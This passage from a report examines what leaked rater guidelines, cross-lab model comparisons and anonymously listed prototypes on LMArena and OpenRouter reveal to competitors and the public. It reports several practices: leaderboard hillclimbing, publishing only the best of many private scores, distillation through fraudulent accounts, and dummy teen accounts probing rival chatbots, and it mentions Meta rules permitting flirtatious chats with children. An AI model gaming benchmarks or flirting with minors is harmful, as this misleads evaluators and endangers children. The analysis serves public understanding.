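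A spreadsheet from Surge was more clearly connected to a client. Raters helping to fine-tune Anthropic's Claude models used it to check which websites they could use and which to avoid. Price (2025), in *Here's the List of Websites Gig Workers Used to Fine-Tune Anthropic's AI*, quotes Business Insider's account of more than 120 permitted sites in fields such as academia, healthcare, law and finance, including ten US universities, Bloomberg and the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* counts more than 50 barred sites, among them The New York Times, Reddit, The Wall Street Journal and Stanford University.

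The list is part of a data recipe, so it has some algorithmic content. It does not show how much material came from each site, what raters did with it or how Anthropic used the result. Anthropic said that Surge had created the list without its knowledge, so a competitor could not treat the choices as Anthropic's strategy. But the competitor could have learned something about Claude's training data that Anthropic apparently did not know.

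Tom's Guide suggests that Surge barred sites because of licensing or copyright concerns, and notes that Reddit had sued Anthropic over alleged misuse of its data. This can't be the whole explanation, because the permitted list included the Mayo Clinic, Cornell University and Morningstar, which all told Business Insider that they had no agreement allowing Anthropic to train on their material. One guess is that Surge avoided the publishers it thought most likely to object.

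### OpenAI's Project Lily

The most recent of these documents concern ChatGPT. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) published parts of the guides for a project in which hundreds of contractors rate answers to prompts from real users. A rater reads the prompt, summarizes what the user seems to want, then rates and criticizes a set of answers. According to one guide, the style of an excellent answer is "clear, natural and appropriately warm".

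According to Hipertextual's *Tus conversaciones con ChatGPT no son privadas* (2026), the rater sees four answers, marks at least three passages in each and explains what is good or bad about them. The rater then scores each answer from 1 (unusable) to 7 (could hardly be better). Too many emojis count as a fault where they do not suit the context. OpenAI also wants the chatbot to avoid phrases that suggest it has had personal experiences.

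Much of this resembles the InstructGPT project, including the seven-point scale. The marked passages are a significant addition because they show where an answer goes wrong, which a low score does not. A competitor could reasonably conclude that OpenAI wanted feedback on parts of an answer as well as the whole. It could not tell whether OpenAI rewarded or penalized individual passages in training, used the comments to teach a model to criticize answers, or simply wanted raters to justify their scores, because the same form would serve all three purposes.

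Cox also reports that the contractors were training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic, or less inclined to flatter users and agree with them. Lawsuits over OpenAI's GPT-4o model had already made this problem public, and the guides show that OpenAI was still paying people to work on it. ChatGPT is a released product, but these criteria don't identify the models that wrote the four answers, so some could have come from a prototype.

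Eight days later, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) drew on further documents about work for OpenAI. One put the number of contractors on some projects at more than ten thousand, a better indication of spending than anything in the Lily guides. Another warned people who check raters' work for AI use not to tell raters what had made them suspicious, because raters could then hide the signs more easily. The article lists several of these signs, including repetitive wording and very fast work, so it may have made the checks less effective.

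An OpenAI presentation that became public in January 2026 revealed a training priority more directly. According to *OpenAI is reportedly asking contractors to upload real work from past jobs*, the company wanted contractors to describe tasks from other jobs and supply the actual files, such as spreadsheets, slide decks and code, after removing confidential and personal information. A competitor would have concluded that OpenAI was preparing its models for office work and considered real examples worth the legal risk of collecting them.

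### A planned feature at Meta

In July 2025 Business Insider reported on leaked guidelines for a feature that would let Meta's chatbots message users first. The data vendor Alignerr was helping to train the chatbots under the name Project Omni. The chatbots ran on AI Studio, a Meta tool for designing custom chatbot characters. According to Engadget's *Meta is reportedly training its AI chatbots to send unprompted messages*, the purpose stated in the guidelines was to improve "re-engagement and user retention".

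According to The Decoder, a chatbot could message first only if the user had sent at least five messages within 14 days, and could send only one follow-up. BusinessGhana's *Meta has found another way to keep you engaged* reproduces a sample message from a character called "The Maestro of Movie Magic", who hopes the user is having a harmonious day and asks about new favorite soundtracks. SiliconANGLE's *Meta is developing chatbots that will send unsolicited messages to users* (2025) reports that users would get such messages on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram.

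The Omni guidelines come closest of these documents to a leaked product plan. A competitor could read what the feature did, where it would appear, when it would act and why Meta wanted it, and could have built something similar without knowing how Meta trains its models. However, Meta was already testing the feature, so the leak may have revealed it only slightly early. A competitor would also have wanted to know whether the messages brought users back, which raters did not need to know.

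### Why the leaks disclosed priorities more than methods

The table sorts the documents by what a competitor could have learned from them. When a document's date of writing is unknown, the table gives the date the press reported it.

| Document | Date | Author | Product status | Kind of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's Preference Ranking V3.3 | January 2025 | Apple | Unclear: Apple Intelligence, Siri or both | Strategic; some detail on how the tool checks ratings |
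| Apple's revised guidelines | March 2025 | Apple | Unreleased | Strategic |
| Google manuals at Scale | Reported June 2025, probably older | Google or Scale | Bard, released | Strategic, but old |
| xAI's Project Xylophone | Reported June 2025 | xAI or Scale | Unknown | Strategic, with reusable prompts |
| Meta's speech files at Scale | Reported June 2025 | Meta or Scale | Unknown | Strategic, with reusable examples |
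| Surge's safety guidelines | Updated July 2024 | Surge | No product identified | Strategic only if a lab used them |
| Surge's website list | Reported July 2025 | Surge | Claude, released; version unknown | A little algorithmic: sources of data |
| Project Omni guidelines | Reported July 2025 | Probably Alignerr | In testing | Strategic: a planned feature |
| OpenAI's request for work files | Reported January 2026 | OpenAI | No product identified | Strategic; the kind of data wanted |
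| Project Lily guides | Reported September 2026 | OpenAI | ChatGPT, released; version unknown | Strategic; a hint about the form of feedback |

The imbalance arises because a lab writes a manual to teach strangers to judge answers the way it wants. They need definitions and examples for this, but they don't need to know the learning rate. Algorithmic information appears only where the method changes what raters have to do, as when Lily's raters mark passages. These are also just the documents that happened to reach journalists, and a thief who chose what to take from a vendor might find more than manuals.

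A leaked document is most useful to a competitor before the product comes out, because once people can use a chatbot, other labs can measure its tone and refusals directly. Competitors could still have learned something new from Apple's January manual when Search Engine Land described it in April 2025, about ten weeks after its date, but probably not from the Bard manuals.

### What leaks add to published rules

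Labs publish some of their rules themselves, so competitors can read them for free. OpenAI's *Model Spec* sets out how its models should behave and which instructions take priority when they conflict. Anthropic publishes a long constitution describing the values and priorities it wants Claude to have.

OpenAI said in the first version of its *Large Language Model Spec* (2024) that it intended to use the document's rules as guidelines for researchers and data labelers, and that it had based parts of them on its existing documentation for training with human feedback. The Verge later reported that OpenAI was allowing anyone to adopt and modify the rules, partly because others in the industry were already referring to them. OpenAI evidently did not consider its general standards for a good answer much of a competitive secret.

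Leaked instructions are more specific than published rules. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says that the public version may leave out details but is "fully consistent" with the behavior the company intends. The Lily guides supply some details of this kind, such as how raters should treat emojis and what earns a 7. They also show what OpenAI is paying for now. A project with hundreds of raters is a fairly good indication of which rules the current model keeps breaking, information that a published rule book doesn't contain.

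Leaks can also help explain why a model breaks a published rule. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) turned the published rules of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google into statements about behavior, tested each one with prompts, and found gaps between the rules and what the models did. OpenAI says that its released models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec. Outsiders cannot tell whether raters never received a rule, received a different version, or applied it correctly to a model that failed to learn it. With the raters' instructions, they could at least check the first two possibilities.

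Google's guidelines for search raters also leaked repeatedly until Google began publishing them, according to Search Engine Roundtable. Google's *An overview of our rater guidelines for Search* says that more than 10,000 raters around the world use them. Search Engine Land finds close parallels between these guidelines and Apple's, including the emphasis on trustworthy answers and on whether a result meets the user's needs. A competitor could therefore have worked out a fair part of Apple's approach from Google's published guidelines.

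Publishing the guidelines did not give away Google's advantage, because the company kept the raters' scores. Hobo Web reports that, according to a court opinion in the US government's antitrust case against Google, these scores help train the models that rank search results. Those models had contributed to Google's "quality edge over competitors". Google had long told the public that rater scores do not directly affect a site's ranking. This may be true of any single page, but a reader of the guidelines would not have guessed how much the scores mattered collectively.

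Leaked documents about Google's ranking system itself became public in 2024. Gizmodo's *Leaked Documents Reveal How Google Search Gatekeeps the Internet* describes 2,500 pages listing 14,000 ranking features. No set of rater guidelines in the table is nearly as technically detailed.

The precedent of Google's search guidelines suggests that a lab could publish its general standards for raters with little harm to itself. It is a weaker guide to whether a lab could publish project instructions, because Google's guidelines describe good results for a product that everyone can already use, whereas the Omni guidelines described a feature that most of Meta's users had not seen.

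### The case that leaks serve the public

A document can show that a company intended a behavior, which is hard to establish by testing its product. The clearest example came from Reuters rather than from raters. In August 2025, Reuters obtained internal Meta rules for chatbots. *Leaked Meta AI rules show chatbots were allowed to have romantic chats* (Bellan, 2025) reports that they permitted flirtatious exchanges with children. Without the rules, a parent who came across such a conversation could have taken it for a malfunction.

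The same argument applies to the milder cases. Someone who receives a cheerful message about soundtracks can't tell that Meta hopes to keep them on its apps. Before Cox published the Lily documents, most of ChatGPT's more than 900 million users probably did not know that contractors might read their conversations. Apple's list of sensitive topics could affect the answers many people get about vaccines and elections, and nobody outside the company had a say in it.

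Companies officially disclose little of this information. SOMO, a Dutch organization that researches multinational companies, reports that Amazon, Google and Meta refused in 2025 to disclose which annotation services they used. It had to reconstruct the supply chain from press reports, union statements and company publications. The vendors also require workers to keep projects secret. According to the Pulitzer Center, Appen forbids them to share a project's guidelines or name outside the company's own systems.

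This secrecy also hides working conditions, which can affect the quality of the work. Tech Policy Press describes Brazilians who checked posts and advertisements, some about politics and severe floods, for Meta through Appen. They earned about ten cents a post, had to check 40 an hour and often lacked adequate instructions, so some asked ChatGPT. In *This is Capitalism*, Luciana (2026), who labels data for Apple at an outsourcing firm in Spain, says that her employer illegally pays people different wages depending on their language. She also says that Apple plays such firms off against one another to lower its costs, a complaint that workers can't make in public if they can't name the client.

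Publishing detailed safety rules can help people evade them, as the Surge examples might. The Scale files also exposed raters by listing personal email addresses next to labels such as "cheating". Reporters can avoid much of this harm. Search Engine Land summarized Apple's manual and showed a few screenshots without posting the whole document, and Cox did not quote the users' prompts.

Informing the public without also informing competitors is hard, since both want to know what a company asks of its models. Disclosing most of the rules in these documents seems to do the company little harm. Another lab gains little from knowing that Apple treats vaccines as a sensitive topic, for example. Meta had more to lose when its plan for Omni came out, but the public also had more reason to hear about it before the messages began to arrive.

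## Comparisons against rival models

Instructions and rubrics show what a lab wants from its model, but not how well the model performs. A lab can measure performance by having raters compare its model's answers with a competitor's, which lets the raters see some of the results.

### Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude

In December 2024, TechCrunch reported that raters working on Google's Gemini were comparing its answers with Claude's. TechCrunch had seen internal correspondence about the project, which Techzine's *Google uses Anthropic's Claude to improve Gemini AI* summarizes. Raters had up to 30 minutes per prompt to decide which answer was better, using criteria such as truthfulness and completeness.

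Google does not seem to have told the raters which competitor's model they were seeing. They noticed references to Claude on the internal Google platform where they compared answers, and at least one answer identified the model as Claude, created by Anthropic. Such an answer identifies the model in only one comparison. But once raters knew that Claude was part of the project, they could look for it in other tasks, and a model can be recognizable by its habits even when its answers don't include its name.

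Raters noticed Claude's tendency to refuse prompts. In an internal chat, they remarked that it seemed to put more emphasis on safety, and one considered its settings the strictest. Claude refused one prompt that Gemini answered with material including nudity and bondage. A rater described Gemini's answer as a serious safety violation.

Anthropic could have learned from the chat that Google was comparing Claude and Gemini on prompts close to the limit of what a chatbot should answer, and that Gemini had failed at least one. The chat was a poor guide to how often Gemini failed, since people are more likely to mention a shocking answer than a dull one. Anthropic could find out how often Claude refuses without Google's raters.

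Some of the raters' verdicts were also less reliable than others. Techzine had reported a week earlier that Google required raters to judge Gemini's answers on subjects outside their expertise, and that some worried about wrong information on topics such as healthcare. A rater who can't check either of two medical answers may choose the one that sounds more confident.

Shira McNamara, a Google DeepMind spokesperson, confirmed that the company compares models' answers as part of its evaluations and called this standard industry practice. She said any suggestion that DeepMind had used Anthropic's models to train Gemini was inaccurate. Google would not say whether Anthropic had given permission for the comparisons. The Decoder also describes such benchmarking as common and notes that Google has invested in Anthropic, so the two companies may have had a private agreement.

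### ChatGPT's answers in the work on Bard

Contractors working on Google's Bard, since renamed Gemini, had earlier used a competitor's answers more directly. They compared Bard's answers with ChatGPT's, then rewrote Bard's to match or beat them, according to a 2025 Business Insider report cited in The Next Web's *Meta paid contractors to pose as teens and probe rival AI chatbots*. Scale AI's leaked manuals showed that the company was working on Bard for Google.

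A rater who has to rewrite an answer learns more than one who only picks a winner. To improve Bard's answer, the rater had to work out what ChatGPT had done better, such as covering a step that Bard had skipped. After a few weeks of this, a rater could probably have listed Bard's main weaknesses from memory.

Raters could also infer more from this job about how Google might use the results. A lab can count preferences without training on them, but it has less reason to pay for rewritten answers unless it plans to train a model on them. The raters could not be certain, though, because the lab could instead keep the rewritten answers as references for grading later versions.

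### xAI and a public coding leaderboard

Raters can also learn of a rivalry from the test on which a lab wants to rank highly. In July 2025, Business Insider reported that contractors had worked to raise the rank of xAI's Grok 3 on a coding leaderboard. According to the certification company AI CERTs, Scale AI's Outlier platform allegedly supplied prompts that resembled the tasks on WebDev Arena.

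Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)* explains that on this leaderboard, a user asks for a website, two anonymous models each produce one, and the user votes for the better one. The leaderboard turns the votes into scores using the Bradley-Terry model, which assigns each model a strength so that the odds of one beating another equal the ratio of their strengths. OpenAI's reward model for InstructGPT used the same idea to score answers.

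xAI did not have to name a competitor to raters who knew the target was a public ranking, because they could look up which models stood above Grok. On January 9, 2026, for example, LMArena's *WebDev Leaderboard* had Anthropic models in first and third place, an OpenAI model in second and Google models in fourth and fifth. Any lab that told its raters to aim for the top that day was telling them to beat Claude.

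The private information was that xAI cared enough about this ranking to pay for practice on similar tasks. Critics called the work "hillclimbing" and warned that a model can overfit to a public test, so that its rank rises more than its general ability. LMArena's chief executive replied that collecting data through contractors was a normal part of developing a model. This is fair, since people who want websites outside the leaderboard probably ask for similar things. But a competitor who knew about the project would have had good reason to try Grok on other coding tasks before worrying about a sudden rise in its rank.

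### Two cases from 2026

Business Insider's *Inside the Unseen Operation to Turbocharge Claude Code* (2026) describes a project on which raters knew they were working for Anthropic but not necessarily which model Anthropic's was being compared against. Software engineers working through the data vendor Snorkel wrote prompts for Project Marlin, reviewed code from two models and chose the version they preferred. Two said they earned $280 for a task that took about an hour, and one said the aim was simpler code that was easier to maintain.

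The contractors did not know whose models they were comparing. If both were Anthropic's, their choices measured progress from one version to the next. If one was OpenAI's, their choices measured how Anthropic compared with its competitor. OpenAI would have been much more interested in the second result.

Raters on a Meta project called Cannes knew which competitors they were testing. WIRED reported that hundreds of contractors had created dummy accounts for users under 18 on ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters. Covalen, a Meta contractor, managed the project. According to The Next Web, the contractors sent the chatbots prompts and images, then copied the replies into spreadsheets. One round, which ended in August 2025, used more than 45,000 prompts. The project was still active on April 21, 2026.

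WIRED reviewed a spreadsheet of 3,748 prompts. Hundreds were about suicide and self-harm, hundreds more about eating disorders, and at least 239 involved sex or romance. In one, a supposed 13-year-old who was pregnant asked where to buy pills. Anyone with the file could see which dangers to teenagers Meta was testing for and roughly how much effort it put into each.

The replies were less of a secret, because OpenAI and Google can put the same questions to their own chatbots. They might also have been able to find the original conversations in their records with the help of another spreadsheet, which listed the fake users' names, email addresses, passwords and birth dates. None of the three companies had known about the testing, and Google later said its own checks showed that Gemini's answers were in line with its policies.

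The spreadsheets of competitors' replies did not show how Meta's chatbot would have answered. A Covalen document said the project delivered "critical datasets for model comparison and compliance", so Meta presumably had comparable answers from its own models. But someone who only copied ChatGPT's replies would not have known whether Meta's were better.

The mention of compliance suggests that regulation was one motive. The US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into AI and child safety in September 2025 that covered Meta, OpenAI, Google and others. Meta's contractors had finished the 45,000-prompt round the month before, so the inquiry can't have been the reason for it, though it may have given Meta a reason to continue.

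### What a comparison exposes

The rival model's answer in these tasks is hardly secret, since anyone with an account can ask Claude or ChatGPT the same question and get a similar answer. The client lab's answer is also easy to obtain if its model is already on sale. If the answer comes from a prototype, it is private, and a competitor could make the comparison only with what the rater sees.

The choice of rival model can be valuable information even without scores. Google's raters compared Bard with ChatGPT and later compared Gemini with Claude. A switch from ChatGPT to Claude would have interested both OpenAI and Anthropic, but Google may have tested against both throughout and sent the comparisons to different groups of raters. One project can show that a lab takes a competitor seriously, but not that it ignores the others.

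Raters can infer more from the choice of tasks. A lab that compares its model with Claude only on code probably considers Claude its strongest rival in coding. It may also have chosen tasks where it expects its model to lose, because it learns less from confirming the model's strengths.

The result of a comparison is its most sensitive part. A competitor that learned its model was losing to a prototype 60 percent of the time could cut its price or move researchers to the subject where the model is weak, but it would first need a reasonably precise estimate of that rate.

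### How many comparisons it takes

A rater who spends the full 30 minutes on each prompt makes 16 comparisons in an eight-hour day. Suppose the competitor's answer is truly better 60 percent of the time, and the rater knows which model wrote each answer. The usual formula for the 95 percent margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the win rate and n is the number of comparisons. With p = 0.6 and n = 100, the margin is 0.096, or about 10 percentage points. The rater has worked for more than six days and can say only that the competitor wins somewhere between 50 and 70 percent of the time. It may be slightly ahead or far ahead.

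A vendor with 200 such raters collects 3,200 comparisons in one day, which reduces the margin of error to 1.7 points. The vendor then knows that the competitor wins between about 58 and 62 percent of the time.

Public leaderboards usually report such differences in Elo points, a scale from chess. A gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one. The gap in points is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of the win rate divided by the loss rate. For a 60 percent win rate, 0.6 divided by 0.4 is 1.5, the logarithm of 1.5 is 0.176, and the gap is about 70 points. In the table, a negative number means the client lab's model could still be better.

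| Who is counting | Comparisons | 95 percent margin, in percentage points | Possible lead of the competitor, in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater, after a day | 16 | 24 | −100 to 288 |
| One rater, after a little over six days | 100 | 10 | 3 to 144 |
| A vendor with 200 raters, after a day | 3,200 | 1.7 | 58 to 83 |
| The same vendor, after five days | 16,000 | 0.8 | 65 to 76 |

Seventy points is a large gap among leading models. On the January 2026 WebDev leaderboard, the first-placed model had 1,511 points and the sixth, from the Chinese company Z.ai, had 1,444. With that 67-point lead, the first model would win just under 60 percent of comparisons between the two. Its lead over the second-placed model was 30 points, which corresponds to a win rate of only about 54 percent.

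LMArena reports a margin of 11 points either way for the Z.ai model, after 3,651 votes. The imaginary vendor's margin after one day is about 12 points. So in this example, one day is enough for a vendor to measure the gap between a prototype and a competitor's product about as precisely as a public leaderboard measures released models.

The vendor could also see in which subjects the client lab was losing. If the 3,200 comparisons were spread evenly over ten subjects, each subject would have 320, with a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. After one day, the vendor could tell that a competitor was winning 70 percent of comparisons in law but 50 percent in history. The overall win rate would not show this difference, which the lab would have good reason to keep private.

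Smaller gaps make one rater's experience even less informative. If the competitor wins 55 percent of the time, a rater needs about 380 comparisons, or 24 full working days, to rule out a tie. If it wins 52 percent, the rater needs about 2,400, or 150 working days. Most projects would probably have ended or moved on to a new version by then.

These calculations make several assumptions that favor the observer. One is that each comparison uses a new prompt, but a lab may have five raters judge the same comparison to reduce noise. The vendor's 3,200 comparisons would then cover only 640 prompts. If the five raters always agreed, the margin of error would be nearly 4 points instead of 1.7.

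Judgments from careless or unqualified raters also push the result towards a tie. If raters effectively choose at random in one comparison out of five, a true win rate of 60 percent appears as 58 percent. Collecting more comparisons makes the wrong figure more precise but does not correct it. This could matter in a project like Google's, where people had to judge subjects they did not know well.

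The choice of prompts can mislead an observer even more. A lab looking for faults may send out only prompts on which its model has done badly. The vendor might then measure a 70 percent win rate for the competitor, although the two models would tie on ordinary requests. The lab can interpret the result correctly because it knows how it chose the prompts, but a competitor who obtained the number from the vendor might be alarmed without reason.

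Producing the same number independently would cost $896,000 in raters' pay alone, based on 3,200 comparisons at Project Marlin's rate of $280 a task. A leading lab can afford this, so a leaked comparison between two released models mainly saves it time and money. If one of the models is an unreleased prototype, a competitor can't run the comparison itself.

### Whether the rivals' terms allow it

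AI developers restrict what competitors may do with their models. Techzine quotes Anthropic's December 2024 commercial terms, which barred customers from using Claude "to build a competing product or service" or to train competing models without Anthropic's approval. A 2026 article in The Next Web says OpenAI bars using its outputs to build competing models, unsolicited safety testing, and attempts to bypass safeguards. Google bars attempts to get around its safety filters.

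A company that trains its model on Claude's answers without permission would clearly break the rule against training. It is less clear whether evaluating a model against Claude breaks the rules. If a lab counts how often its model loses to Claude and then improves the model in the subjects where it loses, Anthropic could argue that the lab is using Claude to build a competing product. The lab could answer that it is only measuring a product it already has, and that AI companies routinely publish their scores next to their competitors'.

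McNamara denied that DeepMind had trained Gemini on Anthropic's models, but Anthropic's terms also covered building a competing product, a phrase broad enough to include some uses of an evaluation. The Decoder draws the line at using Claude to improve Gemini directly. That is a sensible reading, but it depends on the word "directly", which does not appear in the terms Techzine quotes. If Anthropic had approved the comparisons, there was no breach on either reading.

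The same comparison can be used for both evaluation and training. If a rater prefers Claude's answer to Gemini's, Google can just count a win for Claude, which is evaluation. It could also train a reward model on the pair and use that model to train Gemini. Claude's answers would then have influenced Gemini, even if Gemini never copied a sentence from them. McNamara's denial seems to rule this out, but the raters had no way to check.

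The work on Bard is closer to training. A rater who read ChatGPT's answer before rewriting Bard's could have borrowed its facts or structure without copying the wording. If Google trained Bard on the rewrite, the two companies could dispute whether the text was the rater's own writing or was written using ChatGPT. If OpenAI's terms at the time banned using outputs to build competing models, the ban seems broad enough to cover this.

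Meta's project raised a different problem, because OpenAI's terms prohibit unsolicited safety testing whether or not the tester trains on the answers. Character.AI said the project violated its terms, and Google said it had not authorized the testing. Meta called such benchmarking responsible and standard in the industry, and said it did not use the benchmarking to train its models. Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of the AI evaluation organization Humane Intelligence, said a long project with dummy accounts posing as children fell outside what people usually mean by standard evaluation. She called it a gray zone in which safety could become a cover for anticompetitive practices.

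One former contractor worried that Meta was taking data from its rivals to feed into its own systems. The contractor knew what the spreadsheets contained, but not what happened to them after Covalen delivered them, so the worry is weak evidence that Meta trained on their contents.

The amount of data does not settle the matter either. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese labs DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. That is more than 350 times the 45,000 prompts in Meta's largest reported round, and far more than anyone needs to measure a win rate. But OpenAI used only about 31,000 prompts in the last stage of training InstructGPT, so 45,000 answers would have been enough to be useful for training.

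A lab can train on a competitor's answers without using raters to collect them. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's xAI reportedly trained its coding models on Claude outputs* reports that xAI did this for months. Anthropic revoked xAI's access in January 2026, but engineers continued through personal accounts and an intermediary called Blackbox AI. Musk had already admitted in court that xAI "partially" used OpenAI's models to train Grok, and called the practice standard in the industry. The Information learned of the dispute over Claude from six people involved in the work. A rater could have compared websites made by Grok and another model throughout those months without seeing any sign of this training.

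## Unreleased models shown to the public and to outside testers

Labs sometimes let anyone try a prototype before release. These testers have no guidelines, rubric or project name to go on, so these cases show how much outsiders can learn from a model's answers alone. The lab usually reveals later what the model was, so the testers' guesses can be checked.

### How the public gets to see a prototype

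LMArena, which runs the coding leaderboard xAI wanted Grok to climb, opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and is now called Arena. As with the coding leaderboard, visitors to its main site vote on pairs of answers from unnamed models, but they can ask about anything. The site shows the models' names only after the vote, and a prototype's name may be an alias they don't recognize.

Visitors compare models side by side, as raters do, except that visitors always choose the prompt. They can ask a model who made it, or give it a puzzle they have tried on every earlier model.

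The developer learns far more from the test than a visitor does. Under Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the site tests an unreleased model until it has at least 1,000 votes or the developer withdraws it. The site then sends the developer the results privately and removes the model. It also gives the developer the conversations, with personal information removed. A visitor sees only a few answers and never learns the prototype's score.

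Labs also use OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many companies' models through one interface. The lab lists its prototype under an alias, usually for free, and people use it for real work rather than voting on it.

### OpenAI's gpt2-chatbot

In late April 2024, a model called gpt2-chatbot appeared on LMArena and impressed people who tried it. The programmer and blogger Willison (2024) published what looked like its hidden instructions, which mentioned OpenAI, the GPT-4 architecture and a November 2023 knowledge cutoff. His best guess was that it was a preview of "GPT 4.5", since the improvement seemed too small for GPT-5. The Decoder's *Is OpenAI testing GPT-4.5?* added that clues about the model's tokenizer, which splits text into small pieces called tokens, also pointed to OpenAI.

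OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that he had "a soft spot for gpt2", then told an audience at Harvard that the model was not GPT-4.5. Axios' *Magical mystery chatbot is likely from OpenAI* (2024) considered an improved version of an existing model more likely than a brand-new one. Willison's *gpt2-chatbot confirmed as OpenAI* (2024) explains that an error message about too many requests proved the model was OpenAI's by accidentally exposing details of the company's platform.

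On May 13, OpenAI launched the model as GPT-4o. Observers had been right about the developer and roughly right about the model's ability, but wrong about its name. They had also missed the feature OpenAI promoted most at the launch, the model's ability to listen and speak, because nobody could have discovered it from written answers. A competitor following closely would have known two weeks early that OpenAI had a somewhat better model, but would still have been surprised by the voice demonstration.

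### Aliased models in 2025 and 2026

The best-known alias of 2025 was Nano Banana, the name given to an image model that edited pictures so well that people tried to guess which company had made it. According to 字母榜's *Kimi K3.1藏不住了* (2026), a Google product manager made up the name at 2:30 in the morning. Google eventually identified the model as its own Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and kept the nickname as a brand.

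In 2026, several Chinese labs tested models this way. The guesses about three of them varied in quality.

| Alias | First seen | Observers' guess | What proved true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunter Alpha | March 11 | DeepSeek's V4, expected in April at the earliest | An early build of Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro, which Xiaomi claimed on March 18 |
| Ox Alpha | August 20 | Z.ai's next flagship, able to take images and video; some said Microsoft | Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash, which does take images and video but is a low-cost model; claimed on August 26 |
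| Kibitz | October 22 | Moonshot's Kimi K3.1, due very soon | Unconfirmed, but Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23 |

Several clues suggested that Hunter Alpha was DeepSeek's V4. *A mystery AI model has developers buzzing* (Baptista, 2026) reports that its advertised size and the amount of text it could handle matched press reports about V4, and that its stated knowledge cutoff, May 2025, was the same as that of DeepSeek's chatbot. One engineer thought its style of reasoning was probably the strongest signal, because such a style is hard to disguise. Umur Ozkul, who runs independent tests, doubted that the model was DeepSeek's because it handled tokens differently from the company's existing systems. He was right, as the model came from Xiaomi. The Standard's *Mystery AI model suspected to be DeepSeek V4* notes that a former DeepSeek researcher, Luo Fuli, runs Xiaomi's model team,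 which might explain the similar reasoning, though nobody has shown that it does.

Ox Alpha's observers had better evidence. *神秘AI模型编程测试超越GPT-5.6和Claude* (李) describes tests by Ben Davis, an independent researcher who was "99% sure" the model came from Z.ai, also known as Zhipu. Davis sent it 25 prompts and counted the tokens each used. Every count matched GLM-5.3's, a Z.ai model, apart from a constant 75 extra tokens. In four test videos, the counts matched those of another Z.ai model but not those of three other candidates.

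This evidence came from usage figures that the interface reports to programmers, not from the model's answers. The rating screens described so far don't show such figures, so a rater comparing Ox Alpha with another model would have had only weaker clues, such as its frequent use of emojis. The token evidence did not settle the matter at the time. Constantin (2026), in *A free AI model is winning over developers*, reports that another analysis of the tokenizer pointed to Microsoft, and that by the weekend people had lost confidence in every theory.

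Observers overestimated Ox Alpha's ability at first. It passed 8 of 10 software tasks in an early test, ahead of Claude Fable 5 at 65 percent and GLM-5.3 at 62 percent. With only ten tasks, the margin of error is about plus or minus 25 percentage points. The Chinese technology outlet GeekPark (2026) reports that a larger community test lowered the score to about 63 percent, level with a model Z.ai was already selling. Another tester needed 551 requests to get 87 usable results on a reasoning test, and could not tell whether the model or OpenRouter's connection to it caused the failures.

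The most valuable facts about Ox Alpha came from Z.ai itself. Yicai Global's *Z.AI Says Chinese Firm Is Behind Mysterious Model Ox Alpha* reports that the company had served every request on Chinese-made chips, at a cost per token it described as comparable to that of Nvidia chips. This mattered more to a competitor or a government than the coding score. Programmers had speculated about who could afford to give away so much computing power, but they could not tell from the model's answers which chips it ran on.

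Kibitz's name fitted a series, since Moonshot had tested earlier Kimi models as Kiwido, Kiwire and Kivine. An account that tracks new models asked Kibitz to repeat 11 unusual strings that have a special function inside Kimi models. 字母榜 reports that Kibitz got them wrong in two rounds, much as other Kimi models did, while models from seven other labs repeated them correctly. The test needs only prompts, so a rater who is free to write them could run it on a prototype.

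Some details of Kimi K3.1 leaked through software instead. A contribution to SGLang, an open-source program for running models, showed that K3.1 would keep its predecessor's tokenizer and add a "medium" setting for how long it reasons. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the released model was Kimi K3 with further post-training. This is algorithmic information, because it shows that Moonshot made its gains without training a new model from scratch. Visitors could not have inferred this from Kibitz's 3D gardens and castles.

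### *The Leaderboard Illusion*

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) published the fullest study of aliased prototypes, *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They combined records of about two million LMArena comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers. The published records leave out prototypes, so between January and March 2025 they also ran a script that visited the site about 150 times a day and asked each model, "Who are you?" The script collected 5,864 comparisons in all.

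Most of the prototypes answered when asked who had developed them. Singh and colleagues traced 64 aliases to ten developers this way and could not trace another 14. An Amazon prototype called raspberry usually avoided the question but named Amazon in three of its answers, so it can help to ask repeatedly. The answers can also mislead, as when LMArena's own experimental routers identified themselves as OpenAI or Google models.

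Meta had 27 prototypes on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on the leaderboard for images. Google had ten. Several of the paper's authors, including the first, worked for Cohere, which develops competing models. The study therefore also documents people at one lab counting another lab's prototypes, using only a browser script and a simple question. They could have inferred that Meta was about to launch something and had not settled on a version. But the answers did not show how the prototypes differed, because they all identified the model as Llama or as coming from Meta.

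The paper's main complaint is that developers could test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Every score contains some luck, so the highest of several scores tends to be too high. If *N* versions are equally good, the expected excess is

excess = *c* × *s*

where *s* is the standard error of one score and *c* is the average maximum of *N* draws from a standard normal distribution. For 27 versions, *c* is about 2. The 11-point margin on the WebDev leaderboard, after 3,651 votes, means a standard error of about 5.6. Luck alone would then add about 11 points to the best of 27 scores. With only 1,000 votes each, it would add about 21.

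Singh and colleagues also tested this on the site by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059. In a simulation, testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points.

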